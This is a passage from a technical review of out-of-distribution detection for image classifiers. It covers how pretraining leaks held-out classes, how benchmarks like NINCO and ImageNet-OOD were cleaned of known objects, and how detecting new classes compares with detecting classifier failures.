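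Wang and colleagues recommend MLS and the energy score, which combines all the logits into a single number. Both depend on the size of the logits and did consistently well on small and large datasets. For held-out classes, however, they had no advantage over MSP in the large-scale tests, where all three scores had an average AUROC of 80.7% across the ImageNet and bird splits. MLS was clearly better than MSP on ImageNet-R, but that is a different task because the dataset contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. Galil and colleagues found that replacing MSP with MLS made detection worse for most of their classifiers and much better for some vision transformers.

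Krumpl and colleagues found that the category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector for another 21%. When they left out the near-OOD data, the pairing's share rose to 33%, because nearly all the detectors had performed poorly on those data. They recommend testing a detector on several differently trained networks, since many detectors did best on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop them.

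### Semantic distance is not visual distance

Two things can be far apart in a dictionary but look nearly the same. Galil and colleagues give the example of a cue ball and a ping-pong ball, which differ mainly in what people use them for. Things with similar names can also look very different. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that the names in their car dataset may not reflect how similar the cars look. Two model years of the same car may look identical, or the later one may be a complete redesign.

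Another weakness of the ImageNet splits is that they rank an unknown class by its total distance to all the known classes, not its distance to the nearest one. Suppose there are ten known classes. One unknown class is 2 steps from one of them and 14 steps from the other nine, for a total of 128. Another is 10 steps from all ten, for a total of 100. The second class is ranked as harder because its total is smaller, but a classifier is more likely to confuse the first with its close relative. The bird splits avoid this problem by using the most similar known species. This difference in ranking may be one reason the gap between Easy and Hard is smaller on ImageNet than on birds, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

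The Easy and Hard sets also contain different photographs, so their backgrounds and labelling errors can differ too. Some ImageNet images treated as unknown show known classes, and correctly accepting them can lower a detector's score.

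## Experiments with pretrained models that have already seen the held-out classes

Removing a class from the training set makes it new to a classifier only if training starts from scratch. Many developers instead take a network that someone else has pretrained on a very large image collection and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the classes they need. Removing dogs from the fine-tuning data does not remove them from the pretraining data. ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet database of roughly 21,000 categories, has labelled photographs of all ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Collections of captioned images from the web cover even more kinds of object.

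### A pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

Fort and colleagues showed how much pretraining can change the result of a near-OOD test. They took a vision transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%. With this model, the Mahalanobis distance reached 96%, and even MSP reached 92%.

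An AUROC of 96% still leaves many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the unknown images, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 19% of the known images, and MSP flagged 38%.

Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned other networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10. All the networks except the one in the last row learned from ImageNet-21k labels.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
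|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| MLP-Mixer (patches, but no attention) | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Large ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

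Pretraining on the unknown classes is not enough to detect them well. The smaller ResNet was pretrained on the same labelled images as the transformer but scored below the earlier best of 85%. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences either, because the large ResNet was slightly more accurate than the plain vision transformer but scored five points lower with the Mahalanobis distance.

The last two rows compare pretraining with and without labels. Fort and colleagues stopped one transformer's fine-tuning early so that the two models would have about the same accuracy. The one pretrained with labels scored 4.3 points higher with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.5 points higher with MSP. Part of that advantage may come from seeing labelled examples of the classes in the test. It may also come from learning to separate thousands of other categories, which would give the network finer features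 for any new object. Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, which would require removing only the CIFAR-10 classes from the pretraining data.

They compared the 96% with their own performance. They looked at 20 small images at a time and clicked on those they thought belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes rather than to CIFAR-100. Over three sessions and 3,780 images, their AUROC was also about 96%.

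This is a rough estimate of human ability. The people taking the test had designed it, and they had to remember only 10 known classes, whereas the network had to know 100. When the network also had CIFAR-10 as its known dataset, its AUROC was 98.5%. But the scoring put the humans at a disadvantage. A click is a yes-or-no answer, so their AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images they selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images they left alone. Graded confidence ratings would probably have given a higher figure. Fort and colleagues don't claim to have measured the best possible human performance.

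### Giving the detector an example or a name

Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few labelled images of the unknown classes. They trained a small classifier on the transformer's features, with the 100 known classes and the 10 unknown ones as its labels, and used the total probability of the known classes as the score. One image per unknown class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. When they skipped fine-tuning the transformer on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.7%.

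This breaks the rule that test unknowns must stay out of training, but Fort and colleagues were considering a team that collects a few examples of the unknown inputs it is worried about. The result applies to those inputs and not to unknown classes the team failed to foresee.

Their last experiment used no example images. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions from the internet. The networks turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers, so CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of possible classes, without any fine-tuning. Let $s_i(x)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and name $i$, let $A$ be the list of known names and $B$ a list of other names. The score is

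$$p(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{i \in A} e^{s_i(x)} + \sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i(x)}}$$

With only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names as list $B$ raised it to 94.7%. Swapping the known and unknown datasets gave the same 94.7%, because the swap only reverses the score. With both lists, the task is ordinary classification among 110 names, including those of the "unknown" classes.

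### Two readings of these results

Arguably, a held-out split no longer tests novelty if the network was pretrained on the held-out classes. If dogs are held out, for example, a good score may reflect what the network learned about dogs in pretraining, and it gives little reason to expect that the network would detect an animal absent from all its training data. The same problem affects the ImageNet splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, because their unknown classes come from the database used to pretrain many vision transformers.

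On the other reading, the test is realistic because it examines the system that people will use. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, point out that pretraining collections come largely from the web and that users of a web application will submit the same kinds of images. A classifier for pet breeds, for example, is more likely to receive a photograph of a fox than of a newly discovered species, so if pretraining helps it reject the fox, that is a real benefit.

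A pretrained network's score on a held-out split is relevant if the system will meet familiar objects that are merely missing from its list of classes. If it will meet a new disease or a new product, the score may be far too optimistic. However, leakage does not explain the whole gain from pretraining. In Fort and colleagues' experiment with genetic sequences, the pretraining data did not include the test classes, and the AUROC still rose from about 65% to 77%, though the type of network also changed.

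### When earlier exposure makes detection harder

Leakage does not always raise the score. Miyai and colleagues took networks pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, froze their features and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For unknown classes that the networks had seen in pretraining, they used photographs of 30 ImageNet classes that were not in the CIFAR dataset. The photographs came from ImageNet's test and validation images, so the networks had seen similar pictures but not these ones. The table gives AUROCs for MSP with a ResNet-50. MoCo v2 is a method of pretraining without labels.

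| Known | Unknown | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained with MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes | 95.8% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 ImageNet classes | 80.0% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 69.2% |

When the network was pretrained with labels, the ImageNet classes were easier to detect than the other CIFAR dataset. With MoCo v2, which doesn't use labels, they were much harder to detect, and MSP did no better than guessing when CIFAR-100 was the known dataset. Two other methods of pretraining without labels did better than MoCo v2, but still scored 7 to 15 points below the network pretrained with labels at detecting the ImageNet classes, even though both were more accurate on the known classes.

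Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to the known classes. Pretraining without labels spreads the images of a class more widely, so some of them fall inside those regions. They propose skipping the last layer and measuring an image's distance to the nearest training images in the pretrained features.

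They also count CIFAR images as unfamiliar to a network pretrained on ImageNet, because the images are tiny and blurred. By that definition, Fort and colleagues' test involved no leakage. But the network had already seen trucks and horses in sharper photographs. Whether a class has leaked therefore depends on whether leakage requires only that the network has seen the same kind of object, or also that the images look alike.

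A more direct kind of leak can push a detector's score below chance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class. But memos were in both the classifier's training data and the documents used to define what the detector should treat as normal. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, where chance is 50%. After Balachandran removed memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

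Balachandran proposes a check for whether the "unknown" class has leaked into the detector's own data. A leak is likely if a simple classifier with access to the labels separates that class almost perfectly, but no ordinary detector exceeds an AUROC of 65%. The check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It would not detect the leak in Fort and colleagues' experiment, because the detector's score was still high after pretraining.

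### Keeping the classes out of pretraining

The safest way to avoid pretraining on the held-out classes is to train from scratch, as the older CIFAR experiments did, but small datasets of birds or cars have too few images to train a good network. The alternative is to pretrain on a collection with different labels, as Vaze and colleagues did with Places for their splits of such datasets. The network still learns edges, textures and shapes, but it isn't given labels for bird species.

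Places is a better substitute pretraining dataset for tests on birds than for tests on cars. Its photographs of streets and car parks show plenty of cars, including some of the held-out car models. The network was pretrained without labels, so it never learned to tell these models apart by name, but the experiments with MoCo v2 suggest that unlabelled exposure can matter too. A scene network may also have less useful features for telling sparrows apart. If so, a lower score would partly reflect weaker pretraining.

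Another option is to remove the held-out classes from the pretraining data. This is feasible for ImageNet-21k, which has a list of categories, but it requires repeating the pretraining for each new split. Filtering web images is much harder, because a caption such as "our trip to the lake" doesn't mention the heron in the background.

### Image–text models with similar classes

CLIP needs only a list of class names to classify images, so researchers can hold out classes without training anything. A common near-OOD test uses two small sets of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-10 has classes chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has 20 similar classes, such as zebra where ImageNet-10 has horse. Researchers run the test twice, using each set once as the known classes and the other as the held-out classes.

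Scores on this test are now close to the maximum. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces LogitGap, a score that measures the average gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones. Using CLIP, LogitGap reached an AUROC of 99.1% when ImageNet-10 was the known set and 98.2% when ImageNet-20 was. MSP had already reached 98.9% and 97.2%.

Detection is much harder when the list of known class names is longer. With the same CLIP model and the NINCO dataset as the unknowns, LogitGap scored 91.1% when the known set was 100 ImageNet classes, but only 76.5% when it was all 1,000. With all 1,000 classes, the threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 77% of the unknown ones. An unfamiliar object is more likely to match one of a thousand names fairly well than one of a hundred. High scores on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are therefore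 due to the short lists as well as CLIP's ability.

Training on a few images from each known class did not fix this. CoOp, which tunes the text given to CLIP, lowered the AUROC on NINCO from 73.6% to 68.8% with one image per class and to 70.2% with four.

Half-and-half splits of specialised datasets are harder still. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) randomly chose half of the classes in datasets of birds, cars, dishes and pets as the known ones. Their method, EOE, prompts a language model to list 500 other classes of the same type. CLIP then compares each image with the known and proposed class names, and the score is the highest probability among the known names minus a quarter of the highest among the proposed ones. The table gives AUROCs. For the last column, they supplied the true names of the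 unknown classes, which a real system would not have.

| Known and unknown classes | MSP | MLS | EOE | True unknown names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (100 and 100) | 67.5% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| Cars (98 and 98) | 68.7% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Dishes (50 and 51) | 91.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Pets (18 and 19) | 84.9% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |

As the last column shows, seeing a class in pretraining evidently does not guarantee that a model can recognise it when the alternatives look similar. CLIP's 400 million training images very probably include many of these species, yet even with the names of all 200, it could not reliably tell the known half from the unknown half. The same model separated birds from photographs of scenes and textures almost perfectly.

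The proposed names improved on MSP in every row but did worse than the simpler MLS on cars. A name can be useful even when it is wrong. When ImageNet-10 was the known set, the language model proposed "submarine", and CLIP matched photographs of steam locomotives to that name and rejected them. On birds, though, a list of 500 other species may well contain many of the 100 held-out ones, so the unknown classes can also leak in through the language model. Cao and colleagues also used different instructions for near, far and fine-grained tests, which assumes some knowledge of what the unknowns will be like. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) extends EOE with multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, and proposes possible unknown classes over several rounds of conversation.

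*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a list of known names. The method sorts unlabelled training images into clusters by their CLIP features. It then matches each image to the closest word in WordNet, and the most common word in each cluster becomes one of the known names. The rest of the roughly 79,000 words form list $B$ in the formula that Fort and colleagues used.

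With ImageNet as the known data and a small CLIP model, ClusterMine scored 76.3% on the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 84.2% on NINCO. Its average of 80.3% on these near-OOD sets beat two recent rivals, which scored 76.7% and 77.6%. On far-OOD sets, both rivals did better, scoring about 96% to ClusterMine's 89.6%. ClusterMine's weakest far-OOD result was 80.0% on textures, where one rival scored 95.7%. Using a much larger CLIP model raised ClusterMine's NINCO score to 92.9%, a larger gain than its lead over either rival in the near-OOD average.

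ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, so list $B$ contains the names of most of the unknown classes in the Hard split, although nobody picked them out. When Adaloglou and colleagues used a different vocabulary of about 270,000 words, the larger model's average AUROC over six OOD datasets fell from 94.6% to 92.9%. Adding the missing names of *known* classes brought it back to 94.1%, so most of the drop came from leaving those names out. We can't tell from this experiment how much the unknown names help, because the new vocabulary may contain many of them too.

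Researchers also use CLIP to decide which test sets are close. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures four distances between known and unknown datasets in CLIP's features and sorts the unknown datasets into near, mid and far groups. House numbers, the standard far-OOD example, fall in the mid group for CIFAR classifiers and the far group for TinyImageNet classifiers. The method needs no human judgement of similarity, but its distances will be wrong for classes that CLIP can't distinguish, as may happen with two bird species.

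### What "unknown" can mean when the training data are private

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and the training data for many newer models is also unavailable, so outsiders cannot confirm that a held-out class was absent from training. *OODBench* (2026) argues that definitions of OOD based on new categories are inadequate for such models. It tests large multimodal models, but mainly on covariate shift, so its results have little bearing on held-out classes.

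The simplest solution is to keep the usual definition, under which anything outside the task's list of classes is unknown. This definition works for any model because it depends only on the task, not on what the model has already seen. For example, a pet-breed classifier has to treat a fox as unknown even if foxes appeared in its pretraining data.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, instead define "unknown" separately for each model. An image counts as unknown if the model gives it and its assigned phrase a similarity at or below a threshold, and as recognised otherwise. To set the threshold, they take 2,000 ordinary images from four standard datasets, find each image's highest similarity to any of 553 test phrases, and choose the value that about 5% of these highest similarities exceed.

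They tested 37 CLIP-type image–text models on 30,752 images and on a harder subset of 14,285. The best model recognised 80% of the full set and 60% of the subset. All 37 did worse on the subset, partly because Luo and colleagues had selected its images for low similarity under one CLIP model.

Newer models were not always better. Average recognition on the subset was 48% for models released in 2022, 41% for 2023 and 52% for 2025. The 2023 average is lower mostly because of two models trained on deliberately small collections, which recognised 0.5% and 11%. Without them it is 46%. This suggests that training collection size matters more than release date.

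A model's failure to recognise an image is weak evidence that the class was absent from its training data. The photograph may be unusual, or its assigned phrase may be wrong, since many images came from web searches and Luo and colleagues kept some of the errors. Passing the threshold is also weak evidence of recognition, because the correct phrase doesn't have to match the image better than the others do. Each model also has its own set of unknowns, so a detector's scores on different models are hard to compare.

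Even when a model's training data are secret, dates can show that some classes are new to it. A model released in 2021 cannot have seen a product that first appeared in 2024. Luo and colleagues include a category of subjects affected by change over time, and 77% of its images fell into the harder subset, compared with 46% of all images. The model that selected the subset was released in 2021, so this result is consistent with newer subjects being less familiar to it. However, few entirely new kinds of object appear each year, and many new objects closely resemble old ones. This year's phone, for example, is certainly new to an older model, but it is a near-OOD case because the model has seen thousands of earlier phones.

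## Manual inspection of test images: where the boundary is unclear

Experimenters usually count a test image as unknown because of its label in the source dataset, without looking at the picture. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein drew 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers, and searched them for objects from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no such object, even in the background.

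| Test set labelled as unknown | Images that show a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (50 kinds of scene) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The inspectors left out images they found unclear, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. With 400 images per sample, the margin of error is about five points at most, so sampling error does not explain the large differences between test sets. The two cleanest sets are clean for obvious reasons. Human labellers had already screened OpenImage-O, and the iNaturalist set contains only plants, which are rare among the ImageNet classes.

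### Two kinds of contamination

In categorical contamination, a whole class in the test set overlaps with a training class. The Places set includes hayfields and cornfields, while ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. The Semantic Shift Benchmark treats rainbow lorikeets as unknown although lorikeets are a known class. Comparing class lists misses some of these overlaps because WordNet has gaps. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the WordNet tree, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds, which are a known class.

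In incidental contamination, the test class is new, but some of its images also show a class from the training data. A picture of the sky may include a plane, a picture of a table knife may include a plate, and the stripes in a texture dataset often belong to a zebra. The labels alone are not enough to find these cases.

Surprisingly, the Easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark is more contaminated than the Hard one. Vaze and colleagues chose the Easy classes for their distance from the known classes in WordNet, but distance between names doesn't keep two objects out of the same photograph. Suppose a share $p$ of the test images show a known object and get the same scores as ordinary known images. A detector that separates all the other images perfectly would then have

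$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2}$$

This is 79% for the Hard split and 73% for the Easy one, so the easier test would look harder. But MLS reached 78.7% on the Easy split, so the contaminated images look less familiar to the classifier than ordinary known images do. Contamination probably still lowers the Easy score more than the Hard one, which may help explain why the gap between them is smaller on ImageNet than on birds.

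### How a better classifier loses points

When a test image labeled as out-of-distribution has a known object in the background, the evaluation most penalizes the classifier that recognizes the object. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. Both networks accept 95% of the known images at a confidence threshold of 38%.

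One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. The transformer recognises the oranges with a confidence above 38%, so the detector accepts the image. This counts as an error because the source label is "flying fox". The ResNet-50 misses the oranges and wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is below 38%, so the detector rejects the image and this counts as a success.

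Enough images like this can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 40 of 100 "unknown" images show a known object. A strong detector accepts 36 of those 40 and only 6 of the 60 real unknowns, so its measured error rate is 42%. A weak detector accepts 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60, for a measured error rate of 30%. Removing the 40 contaminated images lowers the strong detector's error rate to 10% and leaves the weak detector's at 30%.

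Cleaning the test sets greatly lowered measured error rates. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the share of unknowns that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known images (FPR@95 with ID as the positive class). With a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered this share by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore inflated both error rates and hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

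The contamination also raised the measured error rates. A detector that treats images containing known objects like ordinary known images accepts 95% of the contaminated 57% of Species, so its measured error rate is 54% even if it makes no real mistakes. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were images that contained known objects.

### NINCO: checking every image

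Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a test set that is both clean and difficult without checking the images by hand. An automatic filter would have to detect out-of-distribution images, which is the same task the test set is meant to evaluate. They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these, 35 come from Species, 19 from five other existing datasets and 10 from new searches of iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites.

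The researchers first checked that each class was new. An ImageNet class often has several keywords, and its photographs may fit only one of them, so a candidate had to fall outside all of them. For example, the orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. *Pongo pygmaeus* is only the Bornean species, but "orangutan" also covers the Sumatran species, so Sumatran orangutans can't count as unknown. Northern elephant seals can count as unknown because they fall outside the sea lion class. When the class names weren't enough to decide, the researchers consulted dictionaries, Wikipedia and iNaturalist's taxonomy.

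Then they inspected every image in the chosen classes. To help them remember the 1,000 known classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely labels beside each image. They removed the image if any part of a known object was visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the unknown object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. The displayed labels may have introduced a slight bias, because a person is more likely to notice a known object if its label is shown. Any known objects left in NINCO would then mostly be ones that this type of network misses.

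Detectors still fail badly on some NINCO classes. The best combination of network and score was a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, which accepted an average of 27.5% of the images in each class, compared with 51.9% for MSP. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, 91% of the cat-faced spiders, and 84% of the doughnuts, which look like bagels.

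### ImageNet-OOD: classes that are neither clearly new nor clearly known

Most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training images in style as well as content. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) instead takes its unknowns from the full ImageNet database, whose photographs were collected in the same way as those of the 1,000 known classes. This keeps covariate shift small. But the full database contains many near-duplicates and overlapping categories, and *ImageNet-OOD* describes three kinds of ambiguity that have to be removed.

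Semantic ambiguity comes from the category tree. For example, "frozen dessert" has a different label from the known class "ice cream" but includes it. Every category above or below a known class was therefore removed. This didn't help with living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore" should be above "cattle", for example, but the tree doesn't connect them. Everything under "organism" was therefore removed too, although the final list still has a few people and plants, such as nurses and blueberries, but no animals.

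Visual ambiguity occurs when two classes have different meanings but look the same in photographs. People can rarely tell a viola from a violin without seeing them side by side. An aqualung is breathing equipment and a scuba diver is a person, but nearly all photographs in both classes show a diver wearing an aqualung.

The third kind depends on what the classifier has learned. Suppose its only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". Any feature that separates animals from vehicles will do, so the training data can't show whether it has learned to recognise dogs or animals in general. If it has learned "dog", a cat is a new class and the detector should flag it. If it has learned "animal", a cat is just an unfamiliar kind of animal, and the change from dogs to cats is a covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this a semantically grounded covariate shift. To avoid it, they widened each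 known class to a category one level below an ancestor that it shares with another known class. They then excluded candidates that fell inside the widened classes. (The formal account by Long and colleagues deals with the same problem through the features that a classifier needs.)

The researchers did the other checks by hand. The automatic steps for overlapping categories and organisms left 5,074 candidate classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have meant about five million comparisons. They therefore compared each candidate only with known classes that share its direct parent, as "microwave" does with "coffee maker". This left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours selecting classes and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. This shortcut relies on classes in different parts of the tree not looking alike. Sometimes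 they do, as "aqualung" shows, so the researchers also inspected the 1,000 images that were closest to ImageNet photographs in a network's features.

### What detectors respond to when the labels are clean

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that is usually small for known images, and ASH-B simplifies the features before computing the logits. In the last column, the known images are the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

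| Score | ImageNet photos against OpenImage-O | ImageNet photos against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MLS | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

Three of the newer scores beat MSP by 3 to 6 points on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine detectors beat it by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. The last column is below 50% for every score, so the detectors usually rate a drawing of a known object as more unknown than a photograph of a new object, though MSP made this mistake least often.

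OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes, so the first two columns alone don't prove that style explains the lost advantage. A second experiment controlled for distance by dividing ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, based on each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph in a separate network's feature space. At equal distances, ViM and the energy score still detected renditions of known classes better than new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

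Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The classifier's confidence in "ostrich" fell only from about 100% to 98%. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. MSP still rated the zoomed version as more familiar than 95.3%.

This sensitivity leads detectors to reject many images that the classifier gets right. With thresholds set to reject 75% of images from the new classes, MSP rejected 18% of correctly classified ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ViM rejected 22%. Among correctly classified ImageNet-R images, MSP rejected 42% and ViM 69%.

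The claim that newer detectors barely improve on MSP does not hold for every network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance almost halved MSP's error rate with the pretrained transformer but raised a ResNet-50's from 72.4% to 85.9%. The 13 networks in the other study were all convolutional and had no pretraining on a larger dataset, so the two studies agree for similar networks. Some of the transformer's gain could come from differences in style between NINCO and ImageNet. Testing that transformer on ImageNet-OOD would help show how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from style.

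### Three ways to draw the line

Both cleaned test sets still define unknown images by their content. The alternatives are to rely on the source labels or the classifier's predictions.

Under the source-label rule, an image is unknown if its label is not among the training classes. This rule takes no extra work to apply, gives every classifier the same test, and works well when each image shows a single object and the classes are mutually exclusive, as in CIFAR-10. It also suits a system that collects new categories to learn from, if the labels are reliable. It works poorly for photographs crowded with objects and for categories that overlap.

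One rule is to count an image as unknown only if it shows nothing from the training classes. This is the fairest rule for a photo-tagging system, where "orange" is a good tag for any picture with oranges in it. But someone has to inspect every picture, and the rule ignores which object matters to the user. If someone photographs a flying fox to find out what it is, the tag "orange" doesn't help them, even if there are oranges in the picture.

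**The classifier's errors.** Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should reject inputs that the model gets wrong. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and the monitor should reject everything outside it. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, and others call it failure detection. Its best case is a safety-critical system such as a landing drone, where a wrong answer is dangerous whether the input is new or familiar. It also avoids some awkward questions. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 2, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Nobody can say at what brightness a photograph becomes OOD, but anyone with the labels can check which answers are wrong.

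The flying fox shows how the rules differ:

| Rule | Decision about the photograph |
|---|---|
| Source label | Unknown, because its label is "flying fox" |
| Contents | Known, because it shows oranges |
| Classifier's errors | Accept the transformer's "orange", reject the ResNet-50's "squirrel monkey" |

The last row assumes that "orange" counts as a correct answer. If the answer key contains only "flying fox", both networks are wrong and the monitor should reject both answers. Guérin and colleagues describe their definition as unambiguous, but it depends on $\Omega(x)$, so it is ambiguous whenever the labels are.

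### Detecting failures instead of new classes

A detector that flags every OOD image and no ID image would still miss some of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also mislabels some ID images. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector in 18 tests with new classes, and it typically missed more than 7% of the errors.

The percentage of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common unknown images are. A classifier that is right on 94% of 10,000 known images makes 600 errors on them. If 10,000 unknown images are added, it gets all of those wrong too. A perfect OOD detector flags only the unknown images, so it misses 600 of the 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 unknown images, it misses 600 of 700, or 86%. The case for failure detection is therefore strongest when unknown classes are rare.

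Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Many researchers say they want OOD detection to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. Such a test rewards the detector for accepting an image from a known class even if the classifier has mislabelled it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among the images a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. This measure reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the detector's ability to find the classifier's errors.

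One study compared detectors from four research fields on familiar images, damaged images, new subclasses and new classes. No method from the literature did better than versions of maximum softmax probability (MSP) across the whole range. With a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on damaged images was 6.9% for MSP and 8.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. The order reversed when CIFAR-10 supplied new classes, with 23.8% for MSP and 21.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The study removed misclassified images of known classes from the new-class tests so that the results would reflect only new classes.

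In the test with new subclasses, the held-out classes still had a valid label. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader ones such as fish. Jaeger and colleagues trained the classifier on the broad classes but held out one member of each. If sharks are held out of "fish", the right answer for a photograph of a shark is still "fish", and the detector should accept it. The Mahalanobis distance had an average error rate of 15.8%, against 7.0% for MSP. A detector that is sensitive to new kinds of object can therefore do worse when those objects belong to the known classes.

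They also found that rounding often makes MSP look worse than it is. A vision transformer can assign probabilities so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases their order. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9% for separating correct from incorrect answers. Using higher precision prevents the problem.

On ImageNet-OOD, the ranking of scores depends on the definition of which images should be rejected. MLS was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes, 80.5% to 79.8%. But when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also counted misclassified known images as ones to reject, MSP led by 86.9% to 84.1%. MLS was no better than MSP at separating new classes from known images that were classified correctly. Its small lead came from giving more familiar scores to misclassified known images, whereas a safety monitor should give those images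 less familiar scores.

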